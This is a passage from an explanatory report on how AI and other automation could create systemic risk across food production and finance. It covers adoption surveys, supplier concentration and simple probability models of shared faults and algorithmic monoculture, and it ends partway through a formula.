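# AI in food production and finance as a source of systemic risk

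## How food, finance and automated systems depend on one another

Food production and finance both depend on long chains of small decisions, such as when to water a field, whether to lend money for seed, how much flour to order and whether to accept a card. Software now makes many of these decisions, and some of it is artificial intelligence (AI) that carries out several steps in a row without a person approving each one. Farms and food companies rely on credit, insurance, futures markets and payment systems, while banks, insurers and exchanges bear losses when crops or food companies fail. Many firms in both sectors also buy their computing from the same few suppliers. Systemic risk here means the possibility that a local fault grows into a failure of the whole arrangement.

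Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads or strikes so widely that a whole system stops providing a service society needs, as when a run on one bank frightens depositors at other banks into withdrawing their money. The term comes from finance. After the crisis of 2007–09, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) defined it for the G20 governments in their *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). They defined it as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning the production and trade of goods and services. A collapse in share prices that impoverishes many people is therefore not systemic unless it also disrupts a service such as lending.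 A sharp rise in the cost of a service counts as a disruption. The IMF, BIS and FSB add that institutions too small to matter individually can matter together if they get into trouble at the same time. This is relevant to farming because the United States alone has about 1.9 million farms.

Critical infrastructure means systems, such as a national card-payment network, whose interruption would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists 16 sectors, including financial services and food and agriculture.

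Coupling is the dependence of one system on another. It is tight when a fault spreads before anyone can step in, as when a till that cannot reach the card network stops taking cards within seconds. A cascade is a failure that passes from one part to the next through such dependencies. For example, one investment fund's hurried bond sale pushes down the price, which forces the next fund to sell. In a common-mode failure, many units fail together through something they share, such as the same faulty control software in a thousand shop refrigerators, and the failure does not have to pass between them. A buffer is stock, spare capacity, cash or time that absorbs a disruption before it reaches users. Grain in a farm silo is a buffer that is useful in ordinary years too. *Farm Use of Futures, Options, and Marketing Contracts* (Prager, Burns and colleagues, 2020) notes that on-farm storage lets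 growers vary how much they sell over time.

### Three kinds of automation

Automated systems differ widely. The simplest are rule-based controllers, devices or programs that follow fixed instructions. For example, a refrigeration unit switches on its compressor above a set temperature, and a simple trading program sells when a price falls below a set limit. These controllers are predictable because the programmer decides in advance what they will do, but they can fail when conditions change. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) gives the example of office bots that imitate a person clicking through screens and break when someone changes the screen.

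A predictive model is a formula that a computer has fitted to past data. It produces an estimate or a single decision, such as the chance that a borrower will default, the likely yield of a field or tomorrow's demand for bread. Such models are old and common. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), by April 2025 some British lenders used them to screen, score and price loan applications, and algorithmic trading firms used them to improve the forecasts behind their trades.

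An AI agent is a system built on a trained model that chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. A bakery might ask an agent to keep it supplied with flour for a month, and the agent would then compare quotes, place an order, book a lorry and pay the invoice. There is no settled definition. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, uses four marks of agency from Chan and colleagues (2023): the system pursues goals without explicit instructions, acts without a human in the loop, behaves as if it had been designed for a specific objective, and plans over time. The international standard quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) is much broader, covering any automated entity that senses its environment and acts towards its goals, which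 could include a thermostat if read literally.

Real products combine different kinds of automated system. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) describes an agent that checks a loan application for fraud by running several predictive models and combining their outputs with specialist knowledge. Most of the company deployments that *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* draws on were workflows in which people had fixed the order of the steps and a model carried out some of them. Designers also choose how much freedom an agent has, separately from how able it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates this with an example agent whose abilities stay the same while its user's role changes. A regulator can therefore learn rather little from the label "AI agent" about how much anyone has delegated to a product.

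Evidence about one kind of automated system is a poor guide to another because they fail in different ways. Engineers can test a simple controller against its rules, and a fault they find in one unit will be in every unit that runs the same version. A predictive model can be accurate for years and then fail when conditions move outside the range of its data. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues warn that AI predictions of rare, extreme events "can be poor or simply non-existent", in a policy note based on their December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee. An AI agent's wrong first step affects its later ones, other agents react to it, and two runs from the same starting point may end differently.

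A market crash worsened by simple trading programs can show that automated selling happens too fast for people to intervene, but not how trained agents would trade. Engineers would likewise learn nothing about irrigation valves from an experiment in which AI agents fix prices. Findings about the infrastructure that software runs on apply more widely. For example, a cloud outage stops both a rule-based payment script and an AI agent if both run on that cloud.

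### From seed loan to supermarket till

Before sowing, a wheat farmer buys seed, fertiliser and fuel, often with an operating loan that she repays after harvest. The bank can use a scoring model to approve, refuse or price that loan. During the growing season, she waters and sprays the crop and watches the weather. An automated controller can open the irrigation valves when sensors detect dry soil. Crop insurance protects her, and indirectly her lender, against crop loss, and the insurer can use a model to help price policies or select claims for inspection.

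The farmer still does not know what price her wheat will sell for. She can lock in a price with a futures contract, an exchange-traded agreement to buy or sell a set amount of wheat at a set price on a later date. If she sells futures at $6 a bushel in spring and wheat is at $5 at harvest, she gets a dollar less per bushel for her grain but makes that dollar by buying the contracts back at $5. A miller, who will need to buy wheat, buys futures now, and if the price rises, his gain on the contracts covers the extra cost.

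This use of futures is called hedging. *The Economic Purpose of Futures Markets and How They Work*, published by the US futures regulator, the CFTC, presents it as a way for farmers and millers to do business with greater certainty. Hedging removes most of the uncertainty about the general price level but leaves uncertainty about the gap between the local price and the futures price, according to the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. That gap can widen for local reasons. The University of Idaho gives the example of a mill closing, which would probably pull the local cash price away from a futures price set by national and world conditions. It also warns that losses on futures trades can leave a farmer with less cash to repay her operating loan.

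Only about 2% of US farms hedged this way themselves in 2016, according to a figure cited in farmdoc daily (2024), a farm-economics publication of the University of Illinois. But a farm that doesn't use futures can still depend on the futures market through the merchant who buys its grain. Czapp, a commodity-market site, explains that the merchant has to buy when the farmer wants to sell and sell when the miller wants to buy, and uses futures to protect against price changes in between. Software can choose when to open and close these hedges, and trading algorithms may take the other side of the trades.

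After harvest, the grain travels by lorry, rail or ship to silos and mills. The merchant often has to pay for it well before the miller pays him, and trade finance, a bank's loan or guarantee against goods in transit, covers the gap. Software can check the shipping papers against the bank's terms and release or hold the money. The miller, who grinds and blends the grain, needs a credit line to carry his stock and a hedge of his own. A predictive model can forecast when a roller will fail, and an AI agent could buy next month's wheat. The industrial bakery bakes and delivers overnight, and sells on invoices that fall due weeks later. Forecasting software can set each night's batch, and the bakery's lender can use a model to decide how much to advance against the unpaid invoices.

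When a customer buys a loaf of bread by card at a supermarket, a fraud model at the bank can approve or decline the payment almost at once, while the shop's ordering system books the next day's delivery. AI agents may soon act for customers too. NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials of agentic AI with retail customers in late 2025, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

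The links between food and finance tolerate less delay at each stage from farm to shop. A seed loan that arrives a week late may do little harm. Stored grain keeps for a year or more and flour for months, but bread keeps for days, and a card payment has to clear in seconds. An outage that is only a nuisance to a farm can therefore stop a shop from trading.

### How a fault crosses between the sectors

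The two sectors are coupled by direct dependence, by shared suppliers and by shared information.

The plainest kind of dependence is direct, as when a sale cannot go through without a payment. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, call a one-way reliance a dependency and a mutual one an interdependency. They also separate first-order dependencies, where one system serves another directly, from second-order ones, where it serves the other system's supplier. For example, a miller who relies on a bank has a second-order dependency on the firm whose software the bank needs to release his money, and he may never have heard of that firm.

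US planners have treated food and finance as interdependent for at least a decade. USDA's *2015 Food and Agriculture Sector Specific Plan* describes finance as the "financial backbone" of American food and agriculture businesses. It also warns that an attack or failure in the food sector could do catastrophic damage to finance through the commodity exchanges, though this is a planner's judgement made without a measurement. The link is not always prominent in official thinking. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Food and Agriculture Sector and other Related Activities* lists water, transport, energy, chemicals and information technology as examples of the sector's critical dependencies, but not finance.

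Firms that may never trade with one another can still fail together if they share a supplier. If a bank, a mill and a supermarket all rent computing from one cloud company, one outage can stop all three, along with any backup systems on the same cloud. The Bank of England cites a flawed update from the security firm CrowdStrike that temporarily interrupted several banking and payment services in July 2024. It warns that an outage of a widely used AI model could likewise leave many firms unable to make urgent payments.

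Firms can also share a defect. Many AI products build on the same few foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other firms adapt. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) that a small flaw in such a model can reappear in every use of it. Using different models would help only in part. Members of a working group convened by the Bank of England thought that speed, autonomy and common dependencies could produce correlated failures even among firms whose models differ (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). Food companies are further exposed because they also run operational technology, the computers that control cooling units, milking machines and pumps.

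Shared information can link firms that neither trade with each other nor use the same supplier. Suppose a government lowers its forecast for the wheat harvest. Trading programs, insurers' models and millers' purchasing software may all process the forecast within moments and respond in the same direction, even if each response is sensible on its own. This correlated behaviour could hurt a farmer who has done nothing unusual. *How to Hedge Grain Risk*, by the exchange operator CME Group, explains that speculators take the opposite side of most commercial trades. If every program responds to the news in the same way, a hedger may find no one willing to trade at an acceptable price.

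The likelihood of this is disputed. The Bank of England worries that AI will lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and then exit them at the same time. It also acknowledges that AI could improve risk management, and that investment products tailored to each client could make trading less uniform. Reuters reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) that by April 2026 the Bank was running simulations and studying with foreign counterparts how AI agents might affect trading.

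### What each kind of evidence can establish

A full account of systemic failure has several steps: an automated system makes an error, the error spreads, the buffers run out, and people go without money or food. Evidence for one of these steps does not automatically support the whole pathway, a point that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes about much larger catastrophes.

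Surveys can show how many firms report using automation, and for what. They depend on honest and consistent answers, and they cannot show how the systems would behave under stress. Researchers can use mathematical models to prove what follows if a network has certain connections and buffers, but not whether the real network has them. In experiments with AI agents in simulated markets and supply chains, researchers can isolate a cause by changing one thing and running the test again, though a simulation omits much of what restrains real firms, such as lawyers, regulators and the fear of losing money.

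A single incident is enough to prove that a failure is possible, but incidents are poor evidence of how often failures happen, because firms tend to publicise only the ones they cannot hide. Incidents also need to be sorted by cause, because a wrong decision by an AI system, a fault in simpler automation and a criminal attack on either call for different remedies, even when they lead to the same shortage. Historical studies can measure how much trouble in food or finance has affected the other, but mostly in episodes where AI played no part.

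Expert assessments and official stress scenarios cover events with no precedent. They record informed judgement and can reveal a dependence that nobody had noticed, but a scenario's plausibility does not establish how likely it is. Legal texts set out who must do what and which regulator may intervene. Other kinds of evidence are needed to judge whether firms comply and whether the duties would stop a failure in time.

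## Surveys of how far automation has gone in each sector

The evidence on automation is much more detailed for finance than for food. British regulators have surveyed financial firms about AI four times since 2019, and the latest survey covered autonomy, suppliers and oversight. USDA asks American farmers one yes-or-no question every two years, and a farmer who uses a satellite-guided tractor, a drone or a milking robot can answer yes.

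The two sets of figures also measure different things. The financial surveys count AI, including small office tools, while the farm surveys count equipment, much of which follows fixed instructions. The figures of 86% for British financial firms and 22% for American farms therefore don't show that finance is four times as automated.

### AI in British finance

The 86% comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents.

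The 2026 figures in the table come from DIGIT and from Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). They can be compared with the previous round, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). A "high materiality" system is one that the firm itself rates as having a large impact on its business.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
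|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems from outside suppliers | 33% | 39% |
| Share of AI systems with high materiality | 16% | about 7% |
| Share of high-materiality systems from outside suppliers | 35% | 53% |
| Share of the three largest cloud suppliers | 73% | 79% |

The regulators warned against reading too much into such changes, because the survey's respondents and scope differed between rounds. For example, the 2026 cloud figure also covers other suppliers of computing power.

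The choice of sample matters even more than the year. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites both the regulators' figure of 75% and a general business survey from early 2025, in which only 21% of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI. Large firms were more than twice as likely as small ones to have adopted it, and a general survey reaches many small firms. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) repeated the survey with 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April 2026 and found that 32% of all businesses used AI. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports an analysis by the lettings company Dwelly that put the share in finance at 39%. The 86% figure covers firms that answer regulators' questionnaires, which may have little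 in common with small firms such as a two-person mortgage broker.

The kind of AI in use has also changed. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model in 2024, with 32% of uses. It builds a prediction from many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it, and suits jobs such as scoring loans. Transformers, the design behind chatbots, made up 10% of uses, and foundation models of all designs made up 17%. By 2026 generative AI, which produces text, code or images, accounted for 56% of reported systems. The categories do not match exactly, but the shift is too large to be explained by differences in labelling. Much of what people learned about AI in banks before 2024 concerned predictive models, which now make up a smaller share of the total.

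Much of the growth has been in minor tools. Wraight reports that the number of high-materiality systems rose but their share of all systems fell to about 7%. The total must therefore have more than doubled, partly because the sample was larger. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of systems, up from 22%, and no other business area had more than 11%. Almost half of firms reported ten systems or fewer, while the ten heaviest users had 43% of all the systems in the survey.

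Materiality is a better guide to risk than a simple count, but it measures importance to the individual firm. The Bank of England's 2024 definition included the number of customers affected, the model's role in business decisions and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. A tool that a hundred banks each rate as minor could still matter to the whole system if one supplier runs it for all of them and it fails everywhere at once.

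In 2024, AI adoption was lowest among the firms that run markets and payments, which the survey calls financial market infrastructure. In that group, 57% used AI, compared with about 95% of insurers and 94% of international banks. Farmers hedge through exchanges and shoppers pay by card through payment companies, so the lower figure is mildly reassuring, but it comes from a small number of firms and is two years old.

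### How much freedom firms give to agents

Some 80% of the firms that completed the full 2026 survey had deployed what they called AI agents, and another 14% planned to do so within twelve months. That sounds like a sector that has handed its decisions to machines. The breakdown in DIGIT gives a different picture:

- 80% used agents to support decisions that people made.
- 46% had agents that carried out actions within predefined rules.
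- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which start and complete actions with little human involvement as they run.

One firm can appear in several of these groups. A tool that only advises a person is hardly an agent in the strict sense, because it doesn't carry anything out. Only the 2% clearly fits that sense. This is just two of the 105 firms, so the figure would have risen by half if one more firm had said yes.

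Most of the agents did office work, and productivity and coding agents were the most common types. Agents sent automated messages to customers at 16% of firms, a share that would reach 34% if every firm carried out its plans. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

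The survey figures show that AI agents have barely reached trading and payments, where older kinds of automation were already common. Simple trading programs have placed orders without human approval for decades, and a firm that keeps AI agents away from its trading desk may still run many such programs, so the figures do not mean that people approve most trades.

Firms elsewhere may be moving faster, but definitions vary too much to be sure. The law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey in which more than half of financial firms were experimenting with agents and around 21% had gone beyond the pilot stage. The law firm thinks most of that 21% are financial technology companies whose agents do well-defined, repeatable tasks. An agent can be past the pilot stage and still have very little freedom, so the 21% does not contradict the British 2%.

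The 2024 survey also produced a figure of 2%, but that was a share of AI uses, whereas the 2026 figure was a share of firms, so comparing them doesn't show whether anything changed. In 2024, firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of uses. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that people were supposed to handle the critical or ambiguous decisions. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2% of all uses. A single large bank could have raised the 2024 figure by automating a dozen minor tasks, but it would have counted only once in 2026.

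Either 2% figure could represent almost none of the risk or most of it. Suppose a bank has 100 uses of AI, two of them fully autonomous, and each use has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. The risk of each use is its expected loss, which is that chance multiplied by the loss a failure would cause. If a failure in any of the 98 supervised uses would cost £100,000, those uses together carry an expected loss of £98,000 a year.

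The bank would give the regulators the same answer in both of the following cases, although its expected loss would differ greatly. In the first, the two autonomous uses sort staff emails and file expense receipts, and a failure in either would cost £5,000. Together they add £100 a year to the expected loss, about 0.1% of the total. In the second, one releases payments to food wholesalers and the other moves the bank's cash overnight, and a failure in either would cost £50 million. Together they add £1 million a year, about 91% of the total.

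Even this sum omits the losses of wholesalers who go unpaid, which matter most for systemic risk, and counts only the bank's. It also assumes that an autonomous system fails no more often than a supervised one, which may be too optimistic when nobody is checking its work.

In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of AI agents in systemically important functions was still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Supervisors see more than they publish, and their judgement fits the survey, but it may not hold for long. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) records that agents had grown more sophisticated since July.

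### A few suppliers, and limited knowledge of them

Dependence on outside suppliers has grown most among highly material AI systems. If the figures in the table all describe the same set of systems, then out of every 1,000 AI systems in 2026, 390 came from outside suppliers, 70 were highly material, and about 37 were both. Roughly 9.5% of the bought systems were therefore highly material, compared with about 5.4% of those that firms built themselves. In 2024, both rates were around 16%. Firms seem to be building more small tools themselves and buying the important ones.

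Financial firms buy from a short list of companies. The three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported in 2026. According to the Bank of England, the top three suppliers' share rose from 18% in 2022 to 44% in 2024 for AI models, and from 25% to 33% for data, but the cloud share fell slightly over the same period.

These percentages are based on how often firms named each supplier, not on how much work depended on it. In 2024 the regulators asked each firm to list its top three suppliers of cloud services, models and data, and then added up the mentions. A bank that runs its payments on one cloud and its staff newsletter on another gives each company one mention. The share of essential work that depends on the three largest suppliers could therefore be well above or below 79%.

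Firms also name only the suppliers they know about. A bank that buys fraud-detection software from a small company will name that company, but may not know which foundation model or cloud the software needs. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for systems they had built, and that 81% relied on assurances and contracts from the vendor. In 2024, 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used. Firms cannot report a shared dependence further down the supply chain if they don't know about it, so the survey probably understates how many of them would fail together.

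AI policies have not closed this gap. Some 94% of firms in the full survey had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, yet DIGIT reports that only around half monitored their systems continuously or reviewed them periodically. In 2026, 40% of firms rated dependence on critical outside suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years. The Treasury has already chosen four cloud companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, for direct oversight.

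### Agents that pay and shop

An agent that buys groceries needs access to someone's money, and British financial firms have so far been slow to grant it. At most 9% of firms in the full 2026 survey used agents to start payments or planned to within a year. This figure covers only agents that financial firms deploy, so it would exclude a technology company's agent that a shopper uses to log in to her bank account or fill in her card details at an online supermarket.

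Business Quarter reports that some banks have restricted third parties' automated access to customers' accounts. The restrictions suggest that customers or technology companies are already trying to use these outside agents, but they don't show how many.

Banks cannot yet reliably tell an AI agent's payment from a person's, so any total for agent payments will be partly a guess. If a household tells an agent to keep it stocked with bread and the agent orders forty loaves, the bank may see only a correct login and an ordinary payment to a supermarket. To resolve a complaint, the bank would have to establish which system placed the order, whom that system represented and how much authority the customer had given it. The Financial Policy Committee regards the questions of accountability, liability and compensation as unresolved.

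### Automation on farms

USDA's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025) reports that 22% of US farms had used precision agriculture in the previous twelve months, down from 27% in 2023. The survey question's examples include satellite guidance, yield monitors, soil maps, drones, electronic tags for livestock, precision feeding and robotic milking. A farm that uses one of these counts the same as a farm that uses all of them. The examples do not include irrigation controllers or greenhouse climate systems, so growers who have automated only their watering must decide for themselves whether to answer yes.

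The share in Tennessee fell from 31% to 12% in two years, in New Jersey from 27% to 9% and in Utah from 31% to 13%, while in Minnesota it rose from 32% to 36%. Farmers probably did not give up their equipment, since guided tractors and milking robots last for many years and few owners would scrap them so soon. Small samples in each state, or different readings of a vague question, seem more likely explanations. USDA collects the answers every two years as part of a survey on land values, according to its *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership) Methodology and Quality Measures* (2025).

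Adoption also varies with farm size, which the national figure doesn't show. USDA defines a farm as any place that sells, or normally would sell, at least $1,000 of produce a year, so a smallholding with a few sheep counts as much as a grain business with thousands of acres. Adoption rates among larger farms are much higher than the national figure. According to USDA's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology*, 70% of large crop farms and 52% of midsize farms used automatic steering in 2023, up from single digits in the early 2000s. Agriculture Dive reports that the figure for small farms was 9%. About 68% of large crop farms used yield monitors, yield maps or soil maps.

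Higher-volume farms make heavy use of precision technology, but few small farms have it, according to FERN's *Two thirds of large crop farms use precision agriculture technology, says report*. Each large farm also grows far more food than a smallholding, so large farms' use of the technology matters more to the food supply than their number suggests. A faulty update that disabled one popular steering system at planting time might affect a small percentage of farms but a sizeable part of the harvest. USDA's precision question does not ask who made the equipment, so its count cannot show how many farms would stop together. The regulators' supplier figures for finance are imperfect, but the farm count has no equivalent.

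Other technologies have spread less, with only 12% of large family farms using drones. FERN reports that 19% of large farms that produce milk used robotic milking. These robots matter more than their share might suggest, because cows need milking every day and a dairy that has let its milkers go cannot easily return to manual milking when a robot fails. USDA (2026) reports that dairies' use of technology rose steadily between 2000 and 2021, with wide differences by region and herd size. The ten technologies and practices it lists include computerised feed delivery, box-style milking robots and artificial insemination, which it abbreviates as "AI". Its data predate the current generation of AI products.

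Nearly all the technology in these farm figures is simpler than an AI agent. A guided tractor follows a line the farmer has set, and a yield monitor records what the harvester cuts. Some newer machines contain trained models, for instance to recognise weeds, but the survey question does not separate them out. The USDA figures cover machinery that could fail through a software fault, a lost satellite signal or an attack, but contain almost no information about machines that plan for themselves.

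Many more farms depend on digital services than use precision equipment. In 2025, 85% of American farms had internet access, 29% marketed their produce online, and 50% bought seed, feed, parts or other supplies online, up from 32% two years earlier. That 50% is more than twice the share that used any precision practice, and many of those purchases need a working payment system. A farmer with a thirty-year-old tractor may be safe from faulty steering software but still unable to order a spare part when the card network is down.

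### Mills, warehouses and supermarkets

USDA's survey covers only farms, so it leaves out mills, bakeries, warehouses and shops. General business surveys include these companies, but the British one divides the economy into ten industry groups, too few to show flour milling or grocery ordering separately. None of that survey's seven published case studies covers a farm, a food manufacturer or a grocer.

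Its results for all businesses give a rough idea of how a typical food company might use AI. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 81% named administration as a purpose, 71% marketing and 66% IT, and text generation was the leading tool. Only 14% of businesses considered AI of high or critical importance to their operations, Ingham reports, so a bakery that fits this pattern would still be able to bake if it lost its AI for a day.

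A large supermarket chain may depend every night on software that forecasts demand and orders stock, but a manager who has used it for fifteen years may not think of it as AI when an interviewer rings. Adoption was higher among larger firms, at 52%, but that figure counts a retailer that writes its advertisements with a chatbot the same way as one that fills its shelves by algorithm. To judge the risk to the food supply, a regulator would need to know how many shops could place the next day's orders by hand, and neither survey measures this.

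## Mathematical models of how failures spread

Regulators need to know both how many shops could place the next day's orders by hand and how many would have to do so at the same time. Four simple models help with the second question. Two describe firms that fail together because they share something, one describes failures that pass back and forth between two networks, and one compares how long a repair takes with how long stocks last. Most of the input numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

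### One shared fault

Suppose a supermarket chain has 100 shops, and each has a 1% chance of losing its refrigeration in a given year. The expected number of failures a year is N × p, where N is the number of shops and p is the yearly chance for each, so here it is 100 × 0.01 = 1. It is the same whether the shops fail separately or all together.

If each of N shops has its own controller, and each controller fails independently with probability p in a given year, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is p^N. With 100 shops and p = 1%, that is 0.01^100, which is effectively zero. The chances of no failures and of exactly one failure in a year are each 37%, and the chance of five or more is 0.3%. If every failure instead comes from a single fault in software that all the shops run, the chance that all 100 fail in the same year is p, or 1%, and there is a 99% chance that none fail.

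The shared fault is more harmful, even though the average number of failures is the same. When one shop loses its refrigerators, its customers can go to another branch. Suppose the chain can cover for up to ten failed shops this way. The chance of more than ten failures in a year is less than one in 100 million with independent controllers, but 1% with the shared fault.

Real equipment has both independent and shared faults, and even a small shared risk makes it much more likely that every shop fails at once. If each shop has a 1% chance of failure, with nine-tenths of that risk coming from its own faults and one-tenth from a fault common to all, the chance of total failure is about 0.1%. Shared faults also make backups less useful. A shop with two independent controllers would have a 0.01% chance of losing both, but if a tenth of the risk is common to both controllers, the chance is about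 0.11%. The second controller then cuts the risk about ninefold, rather than the hundredfold the owner may have expected.

The comparison assumes that the shared controller is no more reliable than the separate ones, which may understate its reliability, because a large supplier can afford more testing than a small one. If the shared controller failed in 0.2% of years, the chain would expect an average of 0.2 shop failures a year, down from 1, but would still face a 0.2% chance each year of losing every shop at once. A chain that wanted to minimise spoiled food would choose the shared controller, while a government worried about a city without chilled food might not. Separate controllers are also never fully independent, since a heatwave strains all of them.

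Attackers increase the risk from a shared fault. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two US Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, analyses an attacker whose gain grows with the number of targets while the cost of the attack stays the same. Criminals, who have already targeted supermarket refrigeration, would therefore have most reason to study the most widely used refrigeration controller.

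### Errors that do not average out

Automated systems can also be partly alike without sharing a single fault. Suppose N agents each forecast tomorrow's demand for bread. Each agent's error has variance s², a measure of how widely the errors spread around zero, and any two agents' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average error is

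s² × [r + (1 − r)/N]

The formula comes from squaring the sum of the agents' errors and dividing by N². The squared sum contains N squared errors, each equal to s² on average, and N(N − 1) products of two different agents' errors, each equal to r × s² on average. As N grows, (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero but r stays the same.

With s = 1 and 100 agents, unrelated errors give a variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation, its square root, of 0.10. With a correlation of r = 0.3, the variance is 0.307 and the standard deviation is 0.55. Even with a million agents, the standard deviation would still be about 0.55. A baker who consults all hundred correlated agents therefore gets only about as much protection from error as three independent agents would give.

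*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) derives the same floor for AI traders, and in the paper's tests it was about half the variance of a single model. The paper applies the formula only to the part of each trade that is not a response to the gap between the market price and the asset's true value. This restriction matters because the formula measures a danger only when the agents share an error. If a hundred agents all buy wheat because it really is too cheap, their agreement is useful because it moves the price closer to its true value sooner.

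It also gives every agent equal weight. In a market where one firm places half the orders, that firm's mistakes will not average out even if r is zero.

Measuring r is harder. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the result depends on how much agreement the researcher expects from independent models. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If all the questions were equally hard, independent models would both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the rest. Each model still scores 80%, but they now agree on 76% of the questions, even though they are still independent.

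Jo and colleagues tested this on two sets of results, one covering 72 language models and the other 451. When they adjusted for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some strongly positive values became slightly negative. But the correction can also hide real similarities between models. When they examined only OpenAI's models, the correlation vanished because questions that all those models got wrong counted as hard. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies.

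The cause of the agreement matters less for systemic risk than it does in that study. If every bank's model misjudges an unusual harvest because the harvest is hard to judge, the banks still lose money together. The cause does matter for the remedy, since buying a different model helps only if the models are the source of the shared error.

### When every firm adopts the better model

Firms may end up with the same model because it is the best one available. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop that one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that monoculture can do harm even when no disaster strikes. In its model, two firms take turns in random order, and each hires the highest remaining candidate on its ranking. A firm can make its own ranking or use a more accurate one that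 is also available to its rival. Under fairly mild conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which both firms choose the shared ranking, although they would do better on average if neither did.

A small example shows how. Two food wholesalers each want to sign one of three new suppliers, and only one supplier is reliable. Each wholesaler's own check puts the reliable supplier first half the time and otherwise produces a random order. A shared algorithm does better, putting the reliable supplier first 70% of the time and otherwise producing a random order. The figures are each wholesaler's chance of signing the reliable supplier:

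| | Wholesaler 1 | Wholesaler 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own checks | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| Only wholesaler 1 uses the algorithm | 54.2% | 40.8% |
| Both use the algorithm | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Each wholesaler gains by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had. The second to choose then gets the runner-up from the same list, which may have been wrong. A separate check would have given the reliable supplier another chance of being chosen.

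The loss here is under one percentage point, and later work suggests that such losses are usually modest. Raghavan himself has since argued, with Hedden, that critics exaggerate the problem (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). They point out that people and separately built algorithms also make correlated errors, and that a firm can gain an edge by finding information its rivals lack. They report that if firms can choose freely between shared and independent methods, the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it covers.

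Hedden and Raghavan also show that a single algorithm can combine the estimates of many. In their simulations with 1,000 job candidates, firms that all used the average of many independent estimates chose better people than firms that each used their own. But they also find a serious weakness in shared records. Decision-makers who always chose the option that looked best so far settled on the worse of two options more often when they shared a single record than when they kept several separate ones. If all banks pooled their lending records and the first few loans to lentil growers happened to go bad, the banks might all stop lending to them and never find out that the crop was sound.

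These reassuring results concern the average quality of decisions, which could improve every year until all lenders make the same mistake. Even a combined algorithm can fail everywhere at once if all lenders run it. Markets can also break up an initial agreement. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) reports on a simulated freight market run by language models, in which prices, capacities and ratings responded to the agents' choices. The agents reached extreme consensus on the first day, but whether it lasted depended on how the market's institutions worked.

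### A floor under the worst losses

Nagaraj and Lee address the bad years directly. They measure risk by expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5% of years. In their model, each agent's loss has two parts. One comes from its own mistakes and averages m. The other comes from a shared fault that strikes with probability p and costs each agent an average of M. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall per agent in the worst share w of years approaches

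M × p/w + m

provided that p is no greater than w. The ordinary expected loss is only M × p + m.

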